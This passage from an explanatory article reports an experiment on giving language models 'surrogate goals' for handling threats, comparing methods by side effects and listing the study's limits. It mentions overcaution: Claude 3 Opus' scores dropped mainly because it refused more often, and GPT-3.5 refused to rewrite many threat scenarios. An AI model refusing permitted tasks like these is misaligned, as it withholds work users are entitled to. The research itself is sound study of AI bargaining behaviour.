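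The three-step procedure did better on side effects. A model that treats burning money as bad might try to prevent it even when nobody is making a threat, so the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without a threat. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the models' decisions.

| Method | Change in decisions |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
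| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10% |

The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on general tests. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower, mostly because it more often refused to answer, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on these scores.

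The three-step procedure failed with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results. Oesterheld and colleagues also had to write detailed instructions to correct two problems with the models' default behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Today's models are far more capable and might not need these instructions.

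No agent in the experiment had to choose which threat to make, so the results can't show whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real restaurant owner might answer rumours with an advertising campaign. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to a company that burns its own money would be.
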